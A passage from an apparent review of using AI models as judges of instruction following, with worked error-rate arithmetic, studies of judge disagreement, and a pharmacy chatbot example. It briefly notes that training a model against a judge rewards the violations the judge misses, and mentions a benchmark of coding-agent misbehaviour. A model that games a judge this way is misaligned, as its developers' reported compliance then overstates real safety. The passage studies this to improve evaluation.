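The choice of judge can still change a published score greatly. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The answers met about 55% of the constraints according to GPT-5.1 and about 80% according to GPT-4o. When the judges reasoned about one constraint at a time, the range narrowed to 62–74%. Wen and colleagues found that reasoning models usually did better when given all the constraints at once, so the best procedure probably depends on the judge.

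Peng and colleagues reported that QwQ-32B, acting as a judge, scored 48.1% on constraints of meaning when choosing between two responses. Random guessing would score 50%, so the test probably counted ties as errors. A deployer can't use this figure to estimate how many violations the judge would miss when checking single answers.

Some disagreements come from different ideas of what following an instruction means. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a model answered the prompt "Explain a belief" by defining the word "belief". The judge accepted this, but human readers thought the model should have picked a belief and explained it, or at least considered the definition a poor response. Once the researchers allowed for such mismatches, the judge agreed with people about as well as it did on other criteria.

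Judges also err in different directions. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, compared four judges with human labels. Three missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, one of them by about twenty to one in one setting. The fourth, ChatGPT, did the opposite. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled 200 runs by coding agents. Judges agreed well with the annotators on narrow questions, such as those about reading files, but struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log.

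### What a judge's errors do to the numbers

Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers break the rule on dosing, and the judge misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of the answers that follow the rule. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 break the rule. The judge flags 80 of those and 198 of the other 9,900, so the measured violation rate is 2.78%. About 71% of the flagged answers actually follow the rule, and 20 violations pass the check.

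The F1 scores above don't reveal this problem, because 23% of the constraints in those tests were broken. A judge that found 70% of those violations, and was right in 70% of its objections, would be right in only about 7% of its objections if 1% of constraints were broken and its error rates stayed the same.

Write $p$ for the true violation rate, $m$ for the share of violations the judge misses, $f$ for the share of good answers it flags and $r$ for the rate it reports. Then

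$$r = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{r-f}{1-m-f}$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) corrects the estimate for a judge's error rates in this way. In the example, the correction recovers the true violation rate of 1%, but it is sensitive to $f$, the share of good answers the judge flags. With a reported rate of 2.78%, the true rate would be 1.6% if the judge flagged 1.5% of good answers, and 0.4% if it flagged 2.5%.

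The pharmacist would have to read about 3,000 good answers to estimate $f$ to within half a percentage point. If he read 3,000 randomly chosen answers instead, he could estimate the violation rate directly, without the judge, to within about 0.4 points. The judge therefore saves work only if its error rates stay the same from one test to the next.

Training against the judge changes its error rates. Suppose training removes every violation the judge can detect and leaves the other 20 in 10,000 answers. The roughly 2% of answers the judge still flags are then all false alarms. With the old error rates, the formula gives a violation rate of zero, although those 20 answers still break the rule. Training would also discourage good answers that the judge wrongly flags, which made up most of the flagged answers at the start. The developer needs new human labels to claim that the model breaks the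 rule less often, because the judge's results show only that it passes the check more often.

A conformal bound calibrated on a judge's verdicts has the same limitation. The judge flags at least a share $1-m$ of all violations, so

$$p \le \frac{r}{1-m}$$

If the judge misses no more than 20% of violations, and calibration shows that it flags at most 2.78% of answers, then the violation rate is at most about 3.5%. Only a more accurate reader, such as the pharmacist, can establish that the judge misses so few violations.

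### Meeting the constraints and failing the task

Training on verifiable rewards can teach a model to satisfy constraints at the expense of the task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* that constraints in the prompt may do some of the same damage even after training. They gave 21 models math and programming problems, as well as questions that require combining several facts. Whenever a model solved a problem, they used its correct answer to derive five constraints that the answer already met, covering length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then gave the model the same problem with these constraints added.

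Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of solved problems that the model still solves:

$$\text{SustainScore} = \mathbb{E}\left[J_x\big(M(x \oplus C)\big)\right]$$

The average is over the problems $x$ that model $M$ solved without constraints, $x \oplus C$ is the problem with its constraints added, and $J_x$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. A model that still solved all of these problems with the constraints added would score 100%.

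| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Combining facts | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

All four models score above 90% on IFEval, so a high score there is a poor measure of how well a model keeps solving problems under constraints. In another experiment, eight models had to include one to 16 keywords in their solutions to mathematics problems. They met the keyword constraints more than 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the loss in accuracy came with the first five keywords.

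Part of the loss may be unrelated to the constraints. When Qi and colleagues lengthened the mathematics problems without adding constraints, six models failed 2% to 7% of the problems they had previously solved, compared with 9% to 14% when constraints were added. For four of the six models, the loss from lengthening alone was more than half the loss with constraints, though the researchers call it negligible. Any change in wording may cause a model to fail a problem it had only just solved. The researchers ran this control only on mathematics, so it doesn't explain the much larger losses in code. A manual check also found that five of 200 constraints did not match the original answer.

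In failed mathematics solutions, the models gave more attention to the constraints than in successful ones, especially toward the end. Ye and colleagues' examples had suggested that constraint training gives constraints more influence, and that added influence may make mathematics solutions worse. But the extra attention could also be a symptom of a solution that was already going wrong.

So the pharmacy's chatbot might give a correct 80-word explanation of how to store insulin, then get it wrong once the engineer adds a 100-word limit. The wrong answer could still pass all three of the pharmacy's checks, much as correctly formatted output can contain wrong values.

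### When the rule itself is unclear

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested the spec with requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. The researchers generated more than 300,000 such requests and compared the responses of twelve models. A majority of three judges found that all five OpenAI models had broken the spec in 9.7% of the cases where those five differed most from one another, and in 0.7% of the cases where they differed least.

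The researchers traced some of these failures to contradictions in the spec. For example, its principle of assuming the best intentions favours answering a risky question that may be legitimate research, but its safety rules favour refusing, so either response can break a principle. In other cases, the judges ruled that very different responses all complied with the spec. When asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, some models only refused, while others also suggested safe alternatives.

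The judges had the full spec but often read it differently. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1%, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to about 36% each. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the responses. In one dispute, similar to the leaflet example, a user asked how a bank assesses loan applications, and the model gave a simplified educational example. o3 judged this to be financial advice without the required disclaimer, while Claude found no violation.

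Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. All five models failed on 1.1% of random requests from the same collection. The judges who disagreed also produced the violation counts, so the examples are better evidence of ambiguity than the percentages are.

Ambiguity can also get into training. In constitutional AI, a model critiques and compares answers according to written principles, and its verdicts help train the next model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that under a rule to minimise harm, a model might count only physical harm in one case and include emotional harm in another. Both verdicts then become training data. The paper also identifies principles too vague to guide a choice, such as one that favours the "most acceptable" response.

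The disputes here arise because nobody has settled what the rule means, which is a simpler problem than the undecidability of some policies. Outsiders face a related problem when they test developers' promises. According to *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), it is still unclear what share of documented safety claims anyone can test without access to a model's internals.

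### The case for better judges, clearer rules and partial checks

Judges can be improved, and training with a better judge produces a better model. Wen and colleagues built a judge, IF-CRITIC, from verdicts by DeepSeek-R1. Two other models cross-checked the verdicts, and a program supplied the counts for length limits. Wen and colleagues then used IF-CRITIC as the reward when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. The share of CFBench instructions on which the model met every constraint rose from 46% to 59%. With QwQ-32B as the judge, it rose to 54%, and each training step took about three times as long.

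GPT-4o scored that test, so its errors affect the result. But IF-CRITIC also did better than QwQ-32B on Multi-IF, which a program scores. Compliance in the third turn of a conversation rose from 51.4% to 58.8% with IF-CRITIC and to 52.6% with QwQ-32B. Peng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced QwQ-32B with a larger model that doesn't reason at length. The trained model then scored 76.9% on IFEval instead of 84.5%.

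Rewriting ambiguous rules also makes model judges more consistent. He et al. found this when they had a panel of models judge 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, and they found that telling the judges which method of interpretation to use helped as well. When judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, but agreement doesn't show that they are right, because a check against a word list gives the same verdict every time and can still be wrong.

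The pharmacy could rewrite its rule to forbid any answer that tells a customer how much of a medicine to take, how often or when, even by quoting a leaflet. It could add that the chatbot may refer customers to the label and must send anyone who may have taken too much to get medical help. This would settle the leaflet example but leave "Take it with food" in doubt, and the pharmacist would have to decide such cases as they came up.

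An imperfect check can also be worth enforcing. Suppose the pharmacy uses the judge from the worked example as a guard and gets 1,000 questions a day. Ten answers would break the rule, and the guard would stop eight of them. It would also stop about 20 good answers, so a pharmacist would have about 28 to review. Many pharmacies would accept that work to cut bad answers from ten a day to two. But the engineer shouldn't use the same guard as the training reward, because training would then favour the violations it misses. A determined customer may also find ways to get those violations.

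### What would show that the gap is small

Before testing a judge, the pharmacy needs to know whether people agree on which answers break the rule. Several pharmacists could independently label the same answers, each shown with the customer's question. If they disagreed about 5% of the answers, a claimed violation rate of 1% would depend mostly on who did the labelling.

The engineer then has to measure the judge's miss rate on real violations, which are scarce. If 1% of answers break the rule, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten violations. If the judge missed two of them, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from about 3% to 56%. If it missed 40 out of 200, the interval would run from about 15% to 26%. The engineer could collect more violations by removing the rule from the system message, but these might be more blatant than those that occur with the rule in place, so she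 should also collect some from the chatbot as deployed and from people who try to fool the judge. She would have to collect new violations after each round of training.

A more direct test would avoid the word "advice". One group of ordinary readers would see a question and the chatbot's answer, and another would see only the question. Both groups would then say how much of the medicine they would take and when. If the readers who saw the answer gave more specific doses, or agreed with each other more, the answer had given them information about dosing, regardless of the judge's verdict. The sentence about breakfast and bedtime would almost certainly fail this test.

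The pharmacist should also grade the medical accuracy of answers produced with the three rules in the prompt, without them, and with a reworded prompt as a control. Otherwise the pharmacy might end up with a chatbot that never mentions a dose but wrongly tells customers to keep their insulin in the freezer.
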